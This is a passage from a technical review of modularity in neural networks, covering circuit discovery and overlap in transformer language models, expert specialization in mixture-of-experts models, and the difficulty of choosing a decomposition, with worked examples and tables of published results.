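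Training a model differently can improve its performance on new combinations, even if its architecture stays the same. In *Reinforcement Learning for Compositional Generalization with Outcome-Level Optimization*, Fu and Liu (2026) compared two ways of training language models. Models trained to imitate correct answers overfitted to combinations that were common in training. Those rewarded for their final answers did better on new combinations, especially the more complex ones.

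*Evaluating Compositional Generalization in Transformers* (2026) found that adding equivalences between compositions to the fine-tuning data significantly improved how well Gemma 3-1B and Llama 3-8B predicted the output of code. The researchers had first studied the effect in smaller models. The improvement could come from new internal modules, better use of existing ones or something else.

Researchers still disagree about how compositionally neural networks behave. *Whither symbols in the era of advanced neural networks?* (2025) concludes that networks remain less compositional than people but that the gap is "smaller than ever before". It adds that people also deviate from strict rules. *Fodor and Pylyshyn's Legacy* (2025) argues that networks still lack human-like systematic compositionality.

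Resolving this dispute would not show how the networks work. *Evaluating Adjective-Noun Compositionality in LLMs* (2026) points out that the standard definition of compositionality allows a system to use the wider context as well as a phrase's immediate parts, so a test for strictly local steps tests only one possible mechanism. Fodor and Pylyshyn themselves accepted that a neural network could implement a system of symbols and rules.

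## Shared circuits in language models

A more direct way to look for reuse in a language model is to find the circuits for two tasks and check whether they share components. This requires methods for finding a circuit and testing whether it accounts for the model's behavior.

### Patching and faithfulness

Most of a transformer's components are attention heads, which move information between tokens. The others are feed-forward blocks, usually called MLP blocks, which process each token separately. To find the components that matter for a task, researchers use pairs of inputs that differ in one detail but need different answers:

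- A: "Anna and Ben met at school. Ben gave a ring to" (answer: Anna)
- B: "Anna and Ben met at school. Anna gave a ring to" (answer: Ben)

In activation patching, researchers run the model on prompt A and store every component's output. They then run it on prompt B, but replace one component's output with its stored output from A. If the model's preference shifts towards the name Anna, that component affects the choice of name.

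The replaced output can affect the answer directly or through later components. Path patching separates these routes by resetting all later components, except those under study, to their stored values for B. Researchers can work backwards through the model, starting with the heads that affect the answer directly and then looking for the heads that influence those.

This is slow because even GPT-2 Small has 32,491 connections between components. Edge attribution patching (EAP) uses gradients to estimate the effect of every replacement at once. A gradient can be zero at one input even though the component matters, so *Have Faith in Faithfulness* (Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov, 2024) introduces EAP-IG, which averages the gradient over several points between the two inputs.

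A circuit is faithful if the model still behaves in the same way when every connection outside the circuit carries activity from the corrupted input, B. Hanna and colleagues measure this as

faithfulness = (m − b′) / (b − b′)

where b is the whole model's score on the original input, b′ is its score on the corrupted input, and m is the circuit's score. The score could be the model's preference for Anna over Ben. If b = 3, b′ = −3 and m = 2.4, faithfulness is 5.4/6 = 0.9.

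Automatic methods do not always find a faithful circuit. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) reports small EAP circuits in GPT-2 for several versions of the task with names. The circuit for passive sentences had a faithfulness of −0.52 on those sentences. Comparing a circuit like this with another task's circuit would reveal little about how the model does either task.

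### Names and coloured objects

In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) identified 26 attention heads that GPT-2 Small uses to complete a sentence with whichever of two names has appeared only once. Some heads detect the repeated name and pass this information to "inhibition" heads, which steer "mover" heads away from that name. The mover heads then attend to the other name and copy it to the model's output.

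Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2023), in *Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models*, found the same steps in GPT-2 Medium, which has 384 attention heads. They then chose a task about colours that seemed to need a similar strategy, and compared its circuit with this one. After one solved example, the prompt lists three objects, such as a blue pencil, a black necklace and a yellow lighter, and asks for the colour of one of them. The model always named one of the three colours, but was right only 49.6% of the time.

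The colour circuit also starts by detecting a repetition, of the word "pencil", and ends with mover heads that copy the answer. In between, "content gatherer" heads pass on which object the question is about. When the researchers blocked these heads' attention to the question, accuracy fell to 35%, about chance level. Doing the same to random heads in the same layers left accuracy at 49.9%.

The two circuits contained 32 heads in total and shared 25 of them, or 78%. The circuit for names also had three inhibition heads and a "negative mover" head, which lowers the score of whatever it attends to. The colour circuit had three content gatherers instead.

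The inhibition heads were active on the colour task, but they attended to right and wrong colours alike. Merullo and colleagues forced the inhibition heads and the negative mover head to divide their attention between the two wrong colours. If inhibition heads affect mover heads in the same way on both tasks, this should make the mover heads attend less to the wrong colours.

Accuracy rose to 93.7%, with no new mistakes. Changing only the inhibition heads raised it to 81.5%, and changing only the negative mover head raised it to 78.1%. The experimenters used the right answer to decide where the heads should attend, so these figures don't show that the model could do the task well unaided.

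The effect on the mover heads is more informative. Their attention to the wrong colours fell by 8.7% on average, and their direct contribution to the right answer roughly tripled. The link between inhibition and mover heads, which *Talking Heads* (2024) examines in more detail in GPT-2 Small, therefore also works on colours. However, the inhibition heads' normal activity was mildly harmful, since patching them slightly improved the model's preference for the right colour. The experiment shows that these heads can work together on a second task, but not that the model reuses them there.

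The overlap was smaller in larger models. Merullo and colleagues compared the ten heads with the largest direct effects on each task. The two tasks shared five of these heads in GPT-2 Large and none in GPT-2 XL, although four of XL's ten heads for the names task also behaved as mover heads on the colours task. Larger models may have several heads that do the same job, much like the small networks that learned addition twice.

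### Ten operations on strings

*Circuit Compositions*, by Mondorf, Wold and Plank, compares operations that are related by design. The researchers trained a 58-million-parameter transformer on ten operations for editing strings of symbols. Six change a single string, and the other four join two strings or delete one of them.

To find each circuit, the researchers trained a mask over individual activations and replaced the activations it removed with their average values. They first checked the method on small transformers compiled from known programs, where it recovered exactly the right neurons. They defined faithfulness as 1 minus a distance between the circuit's predictions and the whole model's, and every circuit scored at least 0.90 on its own operation.

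Some circuits could also perform operations other than their own. On copying tasks, the circuit for repeating a string was right 90% of the time, and the circuit for "echo", which repeats only the last symbol, was right 83% of the time. The copy circuit could not perform the other operations. On "swap", which exchanges the first and last symbols, its faithfulness was 0.64 over the whole output, but that came from symbols that a swap leaves in place. At the positions where swapping and copying give different symbols, its faithfulness was 0.01.

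Most pairs of circuits had an intersection over union between 0.20 and 0.30. The circuits for reversing, swapping and shifting overlapped more, at 0.36 to 0.42, but were worse than other circuits at performing each other's operations.

Mondorf and colleagues then combined pairs of circuits by keeping every activation that belonged to either one. The table shows the accuracy of one combined circuit.

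| Operation | Result for A B C D | Swap circuit | Repeat circuit | Union |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Echo | A B C D D | 0% | 6% | 13% |
| Repeat | A B C D A B C D | 0% | 86% | 0% |
| Reverse | D C B A | 27% | 12% | 56% |
| Swap | D B C A | 94% | 21% | 84% |
| Shift | B C D A | 7% | 1% | 31% |

The union was better than either circuit at reversing and shifting, but it could no longer repeat a string. Other unions also had mixed results. Combining the circuits for reversing and echoing lowered accuracy on echo from 93% to 6%. The best new ability came from the union of the circuits for repeating and reversing, which could echo 78% of strings although neither circuit could do so alone.

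The researchers take the new abilities as a sign of some modularity, but echoing cannot be a composition of repeating and reversing. Echoing adds one symbol to a string, while repeating doubles its length and reversing leaves its length unchanged, so no sequence of the two can echo a string of two or more symbols. A simpler explanation is that the whole model can echo, the input still includes the operation's name, and the union restores more of the model.

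### Overlap between unrelated tasks

Two circuits can share components because every task needs them. A model that lost its first MLP block might fail at both addition and geography, but this would not mean that it uses its addition circuit to answer geography questions. A measurement of circuit overlap therefore needs a baseline from tasks that should have little in common.

In an early study, Hanna and colleagues compared the circuits for nine tasks in GPT-2 Small. Every pair of circuits had an intersection over union of about 0.25 or more, but most circuits had almost no faithfulness on other tasks. Even circuits with more overlap did not always work well on each other's tasks. The circuit for naming a country from its capital had an overlap of 0.58 with the one for naming a category, such as "gems" for diamonds. The category circuit had a faithfulness of 0.61 on capitals, but the capital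 circuit reached only 0.2 on categories. The category circuit was much larger, which probably helped it on other tasks.

Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, made a broader comparison across five models from the Gemma 2, Llama 3.2 and Qwen3 families, with up to 4 billion parameters. Their six tasks were addition, Boolean logic, the task with names, a multiple-choice task about colours, and easy and hard science questions. For each of 1,000 examples of a task, they selected the 10% of units with the highest scores. They defined the task's circuit as the units selected in at least half the examples.

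They measured two properties:

- *Consistency* is the average share of an example's selected units that belong to the task's circuit.
- The *specificity gap* is the accuracy a task loses when its own circuit is removed, minus the average loss when another task's circuit is removed.

They used two kinds of unit: whole components (attention heads and MLP blocks) and single neurons within MLP blocks. They scored the units with EAP-IG and relevance patching (RelP), another gradient-based method. The table gives the median consistency and the average specificity gap in percentage points.

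| Units and method | Consistency | Specificity gap |
|---|---|---|
| Components, EAP-IG | 88.6% | 0.7 |
| Components, RelP | 78.4% | 5.4 |
| Neurons, EAP-IG | 3.9% | 29.4 |
| Neurons, RelP | 4.5% | 26.8 |

Removing another task's component circuit hurt performance on a task almost as much as removing the task's own. Neuron circuits were much more task-specific, but they covered only a small part of what the model used on any one example. Replacing activity with its average instead of zero gave similar results.

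The component circuits that EAP-IG found for two different tasks had an average overlap of 0.56. The circuits that EAP-IG and RelP found for the same task had an overlap of only 0.23, so the choice of method affected the circuit more than the choice of task did. Neuron circuits hardly overlapped, except those for the two sets of science questions.

MLP blocks explain much of the overlap between component circuits. Gemma 2 2B has 234 components, 26 of them MLP blocks, so a circuit containing 10% of the components has about 24. EAP-IG usually ranked MLP blocks above attention heads. If two circuits each consist of 24 of the 26 MLP blocks, they must share at least 22, which gives an overlap of at least 22/26 ≈ 0.85 regardless of the tasks.

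Circuits that include nearly all the MLP blocks are also unlikely to show specificity. Removing that many blocks would probably reduce accuracy on any task so far that removing the task's own circuit could do no more damage than removing another task's circuit. The Llama circuits contained a larger share of attention heads, but they still included more than half of the model's MLP blocks, and their specificity gaps were also close to zero.

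Smaller sets of components can be more specific to one skill. Bair, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models*, searched only the attention heads of Llama and Qwen models with 1 to 14 billion parameters. Removing as few as five heads lowered performance on skills such as mathematics by up to 60% and had little effect on unrelated tasks. They also found "universal" heads that many tasks depended on. The skill-specific heads were not self-contained, since the models did poorly when most of the other heads were removed.

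How task-specific attention heads are may depend on the model and the task. Huang (2026), in *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?*, selected the five heads in GPT-2 Small that mattered most for copying a word from a repeated sequence. On new examples, removing them did far more damage than removing random heads or other heads from the same layers. But the evidence that they mattered more for copying than for arithmetic was weak (p = 0.078), and weaker in a larger test (p = 0.274). The same comparison did show task specificity in DistilGPT2, a smaller model.

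### Which earlier results survive

Li and Subramani object that earlier studies treated shared components as evidence of a shared algorithm without ruling out the possibility that every task needs those components. They name work by Merullo and colleagues, as well as *Circuit Compositions* and *Towards Interpretable Sequence Continuation* (2023), which compares circuits for continuing sequences of numerals, number words and months.

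Merullo and colleagues reported baselines in an appendix. One task was to complete a range of years so that the end came after the start. Its circuit had 18 components and shared 17% of them with the circuit for names and 22% with the one for colours. A circuit for naming capital cities had 16 components and shared 25% with both. These figures are far below the 78% overlap between the names and colours circuits, but they are not directly comparable with it. About half of the components in the baseline circuits were MLP blocks, which the names and colours circuits could not contain because the researchers had patched only attention heads for those tasks.

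When only attention heads are counted, the circuit for years shared three of its nine heads (33%) with the circuit for names and four (44%) with the circuit for colours. The circuit for capitals shared four of its seven heads (57%) with each, and the colour circuit shared 25 of its 28 (89%) with names. The overlap between names and colours is still higher than the baseline, but by much less than in the published percentages. MLP blocks, the main source of overlap in the newer study, cannot have inflated the overlap between names and colours.

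The objection applies less to the attention experiment, which tested a prediction about how one group of heads would affect another and did not depend on counting shared heads. The mover heads changed as predicted, which would be evidence of a shared mechanism even if every task used mover heads. However, the result supports only the link between inhibition heads and mover heads, and the colour task normally made little use of that link. Forcing other heads in the same layers to attend to the wrong colours would be a useful control.

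The tests in *Circuit Compositions* in which one circuit performs another's operation are fairly convincing. The reversing circuit never copied a string correctly, and the shifting circuit did so only 16% of the time, so not every circuit could copy. This suggests that the circuits for echoing and repeating contain what the model needs for copying, but not that the model copies as a step when it echoes or repeats.

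The overlap figures are harder to interpret, because all ten operations edit strings and there is no unrelated operation to serve as a baseline. The unions of circuits are the weakest evidence of reusable parts. They should be compared with circuits enlarged by the same number of randomly chosen activations, to show how much of the 78% accuracy on echo comes from size alone.

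## Experts in mixture-of-experts language models

Mixtures of experts are the most widely used modular networks. Their parts have clear boundaries by design, whereas researchers have to search for circuits. An expert can have clear boundaries without having a function of its own, and three studies from 2026 seem to have conflicting results on whether each expert has one.

### How a layer chooses its experts

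In an ordinary transformer, every token passes through the same MLP block in each layer. A mixture of experts replaces that block with N smaller networks, the experts, and a router. For a token with activity x, the router multiplies x by a matrix to get a score for each expert, turns the scores into probabilities p, and keeps the k experts with the highest probabilities. The layer's output is

y = Σ pᵢ × Eᵢ(x)

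where the sum runs over the chosen experts and Eᵢ(x) is the output of expert i. If four experts have probabilities of 0.5, 0.3, 0.15 and 0.05 and k is 2, the output is 0.5 × E₁(x) + 0.3 × E₂(x), and the other two experts do no work on that token. Many models also have one or more shared experts that process every token.

Each layer has its own router and its own experts, so expert 30 in one layer and expert 30 in the next are unrelated networks. The router selects experts separately for each token, so the words of a sentence can go to many different experts.

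### Why balance works against specialisation

Without any balancing, a language model's router can collapse onto a smaller set of experts, as *Load Balancing Mixture of Experts with Similarity Preserving Routers* (2025) shows. Uneven use also slows a model down, because developers often put experts on different chips and the busiest chip holds up the rest. Most developers therefore add a load-balancing loss:

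L = N × Σ fᵢ × Pᵢ

Here fᵢ is the fraction of tokens that go to expert i, and Pᵢ is the average probability the router gives that expert. If each token goes to one expert, L is 1 when tokens are spread evenly across the experts and N when the router sends every token to the same expert with probability 1.

How the loss affects specialisation depends on which tokens it counts together. Suppose a layer has four experts, and the training data are two pages of equal length, one of code and one of poetry. The table shows the loss for a confident router.

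| Routing | Loss averaged over separate pages | Loss over both pages together |
|---|---|---|
| Both pages spread over all four experts | 1 | 1 |
| Code to experts 1 and 2, poetry to experts 3 and 4 | 2 | 1 |

The second router divides the work by subject, which only the page-by-page loss penalises. Qiu, Huang and colleagues (2025) point out in *Demons in the Detail* that training software usually calculates the loss in this stricter way. Each group of chips handles only a few documents at a time, often from one domain, and the software calculates the loss within each group, then averages the results.

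Qiu and colleagues trained models with 3.4 to 43 billion parameters and varied how many text sequences the load-balancing loss covered. When it covered only a small batch, no expert had a selection frequency above 0.15 on code or mathematics. When it covered the whole batch, many experts exceeded 0.2 on mathematics. Balancing over more sequences also improved the models. In the smallest, going from 4 sequences to 512 raised accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, from 41.6% to 43.5%. Balancing over a random sample of tokens from the whole batch worked almost as well, even though the sample was no larger than a small batch, so the benefit came from the variety of the text rather than its quantity.

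Wang, Hayou and Nalisnick (2026) offer a possible explanation in *The Myth of Expert Specialization in MoEs*. They prove, for a simplified model, that the balancing loss pushes the router to ignore whatever all the tokens in a batch have in common, such as the fact that they all come from code.

Some developers do without the load-balancing loss. *Function Over Form* (2026) describes a method from DeepSeek that instead adjusts a bias for each expert according to its load. But Qiu and colleagues found that this method also gave worse models when it balanced over small batches. Additional losses can reduce the conflict between balancing and specialization. In *Advancing Expert Specialization for Better MoE*, Guo, Lu and colleagues (2025) kept the balancing loss during fine-tuning and added two more, one to make experts' outputs differ and one to make routing more decisive. The overlap between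 experts fell by up to 45%, and the load stayed about as even as before.

### Six families of experts

*How Modular Is a Frontier Mixture-of-Experts?* (Salomone, Gandhi and Asaria, 2026) reports the most demanding test of whether experts form functional modules. The researchers pre-registered the test, meaning that they fixed their hypotheses before seeing the results. They studied Command A+, an open model from Cohere that has 218 billion parameters and uses 25 billion of them on each token. Each layer has 128 experts, of which 8 are active at a time, and one shared expert. The test had five steps.

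1. Run labelled text through the model and record how much the router uses each expert.
2. For mathematics, code, general reasoning, Arabic, Chinese and Spanish, select the 16 experts with the highest "lift", which is roughly how much more the router uses them for that kind of text than for others. Fix these six families before removing anything.
3. Remove a family by setting its router scores to minus infinity, so that the next-best experts take over.
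4. Compare the damage with that from removing 16 random experts. The family has an effect if it does more damage than the random average plus two standard deviations.
5. Call the family selective if the worst damage elsewhere is at most a third of the damage to its own kind of text.

The researchers measured damage as the rise in average loss per token, in nats. A rise of one nat means the probability of the right token falls by a factor of about 2.7. In the main results, they compared languages only with other languages and capabilities only with other capabilities.

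| Family | Damage to its own text (95% interval) | Random threshold | Worst damage elsewhere | Passes pre-registered rule | Passes stricter rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arabic | 1.80 (1.73–1.86) | 0.64 | 0.43 (English) | Yes | Yes |
| Spanish | 1.29 (1.23–1.36) | 0.58 | 0.43 (Arabic) | Yes, by 0.002 | No |
| Chinese | 0.63 (0.59–0.67) | 0.42 | 0.37 (English) | No | No |
| Mathematics | 0.37 (0.33–0.41) | 0.15 | 0.08 (general) | Yes | No |
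| Code | 0.49 (0.39–0.61) | 0.08 | 0.17 (mathematics) | No, by 0.009 | No |
| General | 0.10 (0.05–0.16) | 0.19 | – | No | No |

Three families passed the pre-registered rule, but only the Arabic family clearly passed a stricter one, which uses the least favourable end of each confidence interval. The headline figure of one module in six depends on this stricter rule. Removing the Arabic family raised the model's perplexity (a measure of how poorly it predicts text) on Arabic from 8.2 to 49. For the mathematics family to pass the stricter rule, removing it would have had to cause damage elsewhere that was reliably below 0.11, a third of 0.33.

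Several findings about selectivity also depended on the measurement. The Spanish family was clearly selective on one collection of texts but only barely on Wikipedia articles. The mathematics family looked selective when the researchers measured the probability of correct solutions, but not when the model had to solve problems. In the problem-solving tests, removing the family lowered accuracy by 16 percentage points on mathematics and 11 on general reasoning. These tests had only 25 and 80 questions, so the drops amount to about 4 and 9 questions. Removing the code family had no measurable effect on 60 programming problems, but it raised the loss on the text of such problems by 1.29 nats and on mathematical text by 0.62.

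Salomone and colleagues suggest that languages separate more easily than capabilities because routing can detect a distinct script and vocabulary, whereas mathematics and code share computations. Chinese is a problem for this explanation, because its family failed even though its script is just as distinct.

A repeat with the model's weights at full precision gave the same verdict under the stricter rule, so compression of the weights was not to blame. Three features of the design may still have made modules harder to find:

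- The paper identifies experts by number alone and removes them in every layer, so a family seems to be the same 16 numbers throughout the model. Since experts with the same number in different layers are unrelated, this could mix specialised experts with unspecialised ones.
- Removing any 16 experts does some general damage. The selectivity rule does not subtract it, which makes the rule harder to pass for families with small effects.
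- As a check, the researchers applied their method to Qwen3-30B-A3B, a model with known differences between its language and task experts. They recovered these differences, but the reported result concerns routing, so it doesn't show that the ablation test would detect a known module.

### Busy experts and important experts

How often the router used an expert was a poor guide to what depended on it. When Salomone and colleagues removed up to 32 of the experts used most across all kinds of text, accuracy on general reasoning fell gradually, by about 11 percentage points at most. They say lift was loosely related to the size of the damage, citing Arabic and mathematics as having the highest lift and the strongest effects. But in their main results, the effect for mathematics was smaller than for code or any of the languages, and high lift did not guarantee selectivity.

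In *From Observation to Intervention*, Engmann, Adriano and Giese (2026) tested this directly at the level of single tokens in three smaller models. They ranked the active experts by each of four statistics, such as how often the router chose an expert across all the text, then compared the damage from removing the top expert with the damage from removing the bottom one. In 60 comparisons of 200 tokens each, no statistic reliably predicted which removal would do more harm. The effect sizes (the average difference divided by its standard deviation) were all below 0.23.

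The router's weight for the token predicted the damage only in the last layer of one model, OLMoE, where the effect size was 0.231. The largest of the other 60 effect sizes was only slightly smaller, so the experiment cannot rule out small effects for the general statistics.

Redundancy explains much of this. OLMoE uses eight experts per token, and removing the seven with the highest weights from one layer raised the loss by less than 0.083 nats on average in the tested layers among the first ten, but by 0.431 in the last layer. Removing a single expert can still matter in particular cases. *Geometric Routing Enables Causal Expert Control in Mixture of Experts* (2026) reports that removing one expert from a model with a different kind of router lowered the probability of "brain" after "The patient was diagnosed with a serious" from 15.6% to 3.9%. The researchers chose the expert with the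 highest weight for that prompt, so this example is weak evidence about typical experts.

### Experts with narrow jobs

Herbst, Wermter and Lee (2026), in *The Expert Strikes Back*, reach a more optimistic conclusion by examining one expert at a time. They argue that experts specialise in small tasks rather than in broad subjects or particular words. For example, one expert in the last layer of OLMoE closes brackets in LaTeX. Another, in an early layer, completes chemical names, and one in Qwen3 responds to the administrative geography of Iran.

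To find these roles, the researchers collected the 20 passages in which an expert made its largest contributions, measured as the size of its output times its routing weight. A language model described the expert's role in one sentence. In a separate call, the same model used this description to distinguish passages in which the expert was active from passages in which other experts were. The researchers did this for every expert in 14 layers of three models, and most descriptions scored above 0.8 on F1, where 1 is perfect.

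They also compared neurons in experts with neurons in ordinary models, using 12 models and 58 concepts, such as parts of speech. A single neuron in an expert usually indicated a concept more accurately than one in an ordinary model, and the advantage was larger when the model activated a smaller share of its experts. The comparison probably favours experts somewhat, because they tested each expert only on tokens the router had sent to it.

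None of this shows that a model needs an expert for its described role. To get closer to cause and effect, Herbst and colleagues chose 30 OLMoE experts and wrote 20 prompts for each, with a target word that the expert should promote. In most cases, the expert was among the eight that contributed most directly to that word. But only eight experts are active for each token, so an expert could reach the top eight just by being selected and contributing positively to the word. The router did not select the same experts on 80% of prompts written for other experts, which is also unremarkable, since an average OLMoE expert is inactive on 87.5% of tokens. The researchers did not remove any experts to test whether the model needed them.

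A description based on an expert's strongest contributions may also capture only one of its functions. In *RouterInterp*, Lasy, Cai and Ayonrinde (2026) instead looked for the features of the model's activity that best predicted when the router would choose an expert. They took the top 20 features for each expert and assigned each feature to one of about 50 topics based on its meaning. The 20 features should all fall under one topic if the expert has a single subject, while 20 random features would cover about 16.6 topics. The average was 10.8 topics in OLMoE's last layer and 11.3 in a late layer of gpt-oss-20b, an open model from OpenAI, so the experts were more coherent than chance but far from having one subject each.

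Lasy and colleagues suggest two reasons: unrelated topics rarely occur together, so one expert can handle them with little interference, and load balancing over small batches forces the router to spread similar text across many experts.

### Neurons inside the experts

If one expert serves several domains, the specialised parts may be smaller than an expert. In November 2026, Zhou, Zheng and colleagues, in *Understanding Mixture-of-Experts Language Models Beyond Expert Boundaries*, tested this in six models. They scored each neuron's importance for a domain as

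I = √(Σ (p × a)²) × ‖w‖

where p is the routing weight of the neuron's expert, a is the neuron's activation, ‖w‖ is the size of its output weights, and the sum runs over all tokens. They then selected the top 6.25% of neurons in each layer for chat, mathematics, medicine, code and Chinese text.

Two samples from the same domain shared 58% to 74% of their selected neurons. Samples from different domains shared 15% to 24%, so the domains use mostly different neurons, though they overlap more than random selections would (about 6%). Samples on the same subject shared only 35% when one was multiple-choice and the other free-text, averaged over several selection sizes. Elhelo and colleagues similarly found that models use different components for the same fact in different formats.

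The specialised neurons were spread across experts, but unevenly. Depending on the domain, 66% to 83% of the neurons selected for that domain alone were in the 13% to 23% of experts that held more than their share of them. The router also tended to select those experts more often for that domain. This could explain why routing records show some preference for domains even though most experts serve several.

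Ablation confirmed that the selected neurons matter. Removing the top 10% for code reduced scores on two programming tests to at most 0.4% in every model, while removing a random 10% lowered scores on any test by at most 15.9 percentage points. But Zhou and colleagues tested each ablated model only on tasks from the matching domain, so they did not check whether removing the code neurons also ruined performance in mathematics. A score near zero could reflect a general loss of the ability to write coherent answers. In Qwen3, removing a random 25% of neurons also reduced scores on both programming tests to almost zero.

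### How far the studies conflict

The finding that some experts are narrow is compatible with the failure of the families. The mathematics family contains experts that the router uses more for mathematics than for other text. Some may close brackets and others may continue sequences of digits, and code requires both operations. Removing the family would then damage performance on code as well, even if each expert had a single precise job. So a network that reuses small operations can fail a test based on broad subjects.

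The studies also test different things. Herbst and colleagues test what an expert contributes when it is active. Salomone and colleagues test what the model loses when 16 experts are missing and others replace them, so they could miss a function that other experts can also perform. Zhou and colleagues remove neurons from many experts at once and leave the routers in place, so nothing replaces the removed neurons.

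The main disagreement is over how specialized a single expert is. Herbst and colleagues think one sentence can usually describe what an expert does, while Lasy and colleagues find features from about 11 topics in an average expert, and Zhou and colleagues find neurons for several domains in the same expert. All three studied versions of OLMoE, so the choice of model probably doesn't fully explain the disagreement. A good test would be to remove one expert with a known description and compare how much performance drops on text that fits the description and on text that doesn't. The control would be to remove other experts from the same layer that are used equally often.

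For now, the evidence that each expert has several functions seems stronger, because the descriptions came from the passages where each expert contributed most, and those passages may not represent what it does elsewhere.

### Training experts to work without the rest

Developers can train experts to work separately. Some methods, such as FlexOlmo (2025), divide the training data into domains that people choose in advance, train separate experts on each, and merge them into one model. *EMO* (Wang, Bhagia and Min, 2026) avoids the need to choose domains by assuming that the words of a document usually belong to one domain.

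For each document, their router averages its probabilities over all tokens and selects a pool of d experts. Every token in the document must then choose its eight active experts from that pool. The pool size d varies randomly between documents so that the model learns to work with different sizes. The balancing loss covers many documents at once, for the reason Qiu and colleagues gave, since balancing within a document would work against the shared pool.

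The researchers trained EMO and a standard mixture of experts on a trillion tokens. Both models had 14 billion parameters and 128 experts per layer, including one shared expert. The complete models performed similarly. EMO scored 42.8% on MMLU and the standard model 42.4%, but EMO was slightly worse on school mathematics (12.0% against 13.9%).

They then kept only the experts that the router used most for one subject, such as physics or history, and tested the reduced model on that subject.

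| Experts kept | Accuracy lost, EMO | Accuracy lost, standard model |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | About 1 percentage point | About 10 percentage points |
| 12.5% | About 3 percentage points | About 15 percentage points |

Guessing gives 25% on MMLU, so a loss of 15 points there would remove most of the standard model's advantage over guessing. Random subsets of the same size quickly fell to chance, so the choice of experts mattered. EMO's subsets also matched or beat models of the same size trained from scratch, a comparison that many of the adapters described earlier failed.

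The difference probably arises because the two models' experts specialise in different things. When the researchers grouped tokens by their routing, the standard model's groups were mostly grammatical, such as prepositions and definite articles. Every document contains such words, so a subset of experts chosen for physics still needs the other experts. EMO's groups corresponded to subjects such as health or US politics. The standard model's grammatical experts may be the better example of reuse, because the same expert can be used for documents on any subject.

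EMO's subsets are only partly self-contained, because they still rely on the model's attention layers and shared expert. The experiment shows that a subset can handle a subject, but not that the model can handle other subjects without that subset. Wang, Bhagia and Min suggest switching off groups of experts to block unwanted abilities, but this would require both to be true.

They also tried a simple form of recombination. They fine-tuned a subset of 32 experts by itself and put it back in place of the original 32. The full model improved, though it did not do as well as the fine-tuned subset alone.

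## Measuring when the right decomposition is unknown

Salomone and colleagues had to choose the six categories, such as mathematics and code, that they tested in a language model. Most of the other tests also depend on a list of subtasks chosen in advance, but natural language and photographs do not come with one.

Someone has to name the subtasks, and Sun and Guyon observe that dividing a task into dissimilar subtasks usually takes expert knowledge. One of their examples is a system for reading Amharic that uses one part to recognise the consonant in each character and another to recognise the vowel. Nothing in the images marks this division, and a network could learn to recognise whole characters instead.

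The experimenter must also choose the unit (such as weights, neurons or experts) and the level of detail. Arithmetic, addition and carrying a digit are all reasonable functions to look for, and a network could have a module for one but not the others.

The hardest choice is how much sharing to expect. The two sums that Csordás and colleagues tested required the same operation, but most pairs of language tasks are only partly alike. Translating a recipe and translating a contract into French have a lot in common, but nobody knows how many weights an ideal network would use for both. It is therefore hard to tell whether a 30% overlap in weights is evidence for or against modularity.

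### Several correct ways to add

Even a task with exact rules can have more than one correct decomposition. Suppose the task is to add 47 and 85 when numbers wrap around at 113. A person adds the units, carries 1, adds the tens to get 132, and subtracts 113 to get 19. The obvious subtasks are adding digits, carrying, and comparing the total with 113.

Trained networks have solved this kind of problem with rotations instead. They represent each number as an angle on a circle, like the hours on a clock, and add the angles to find the sum. This method uses no digits or carries, so a search for a "carry module" would fail even if the network were cleanly divided in some other way.

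*The Clock and the Pizza* (Zhong et al., 2023) showed that similar networks can learn different algorithms for modular addition. Both algorithms represent numbers as points on circles, like the hours on a clock. To add 3 and 5 on a 12-hour clock, the "clock" algorithm starts at 3 and rotates five hours to 8. The "pizza" algorithm takes the midpoint of the straight line between 3 and 5, which lies in the direction of 4. The midpoint of 9 and 11 lies in the opposite direction, towards 10. Both pairs add up to 8, since 20 wraps around to 8, so the network can compute the sum from the line through the midpoint and the centre. This doesn't work for 1 and 7, whose midpoint is the centre, so the network needs other circles with different spacing for such pairs.

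As with the two routes to a(a + b), correct answers alone do not show which algorithm a network uses.

### Several explanations of one network

Looking inside the network may not show which decomposition is right either. Suppose a network computes "exclusive or", which is 1 if exactly one of the inputs a and b is 1. One hidden unit computes a + b, and another is 1 only when both inputs are 1. The network subtracts twice the second unit from the first and outputs 1 if the result is above 0.5.

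The unit that contains a + b has at least two interpretations. If any value above zero counts as "true", the unit means "at least one input is 1", and the network computes "at least one but not both". If only a value of exactly 1 counts as "true", the unit already contains the network's answer. Both interpretations fit all four possible inputs.

Swapping activity between inputs can distinguish the two explanations. Taking the a + b unit's value from the input (1, 1) and the other unit's value from (0, 1) gives 2 and 0. The network then outputs 1, as "at least one but not both" predicts. If the a + b unit had already contained the answer, the network should have output 0.

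However, swapping does not always narrow the candidates to a single explanation. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, trained networks on simple logical functions and kept them small enough to check every candidate explanation. In a network for exclusive or with two hidden layers of three units each, they found several circuits that reproduced the network's behaviour perfectly, and they could interpret the units of a single circuit as logic gates in more than one way. They also started from two candidate algorithms and used swapping to look for units that matched each algorithm's intermediate steps. Both algorithms matched perfectly, each in several places.

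Exclusive or has only four possible inputs, so an explanation can be tested on few cases. A larger task would rule out more explanations, but it would also allow many more candidates.

Méloux and colleagues discuss whether an explanation must be unique or only needs to help people predict and control the network. The weaker standard may be enough for repairing a model. It is less helpful for deciding whether a network reuses a multiplier, because one acceptable explanation could contain a single multiplier and another could contain two.

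Something similar happens in language models. Yavuz (2026), in *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, tested questions that need two steps, such as naming the capital of the country where the Eiffel Tower stands. For each question, Yavuz selected 12 neurons and replaced their activity with activity from the first step alone ("Which country?"). In 28 of 32 cases across three small models, the model ranked the intermediate answer (such as "France") above the final one ("Paris"). Replacing the activity of 12 random neurons never had this effect.

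Yavuz then tested all 4,096 subsets of each group of 12 neurons. The smallest subset that changed the preference contained one to eight neurons, depending on the case. In 17 of the 28 cases, two subsets with no neurons in common could each change the preference alone.

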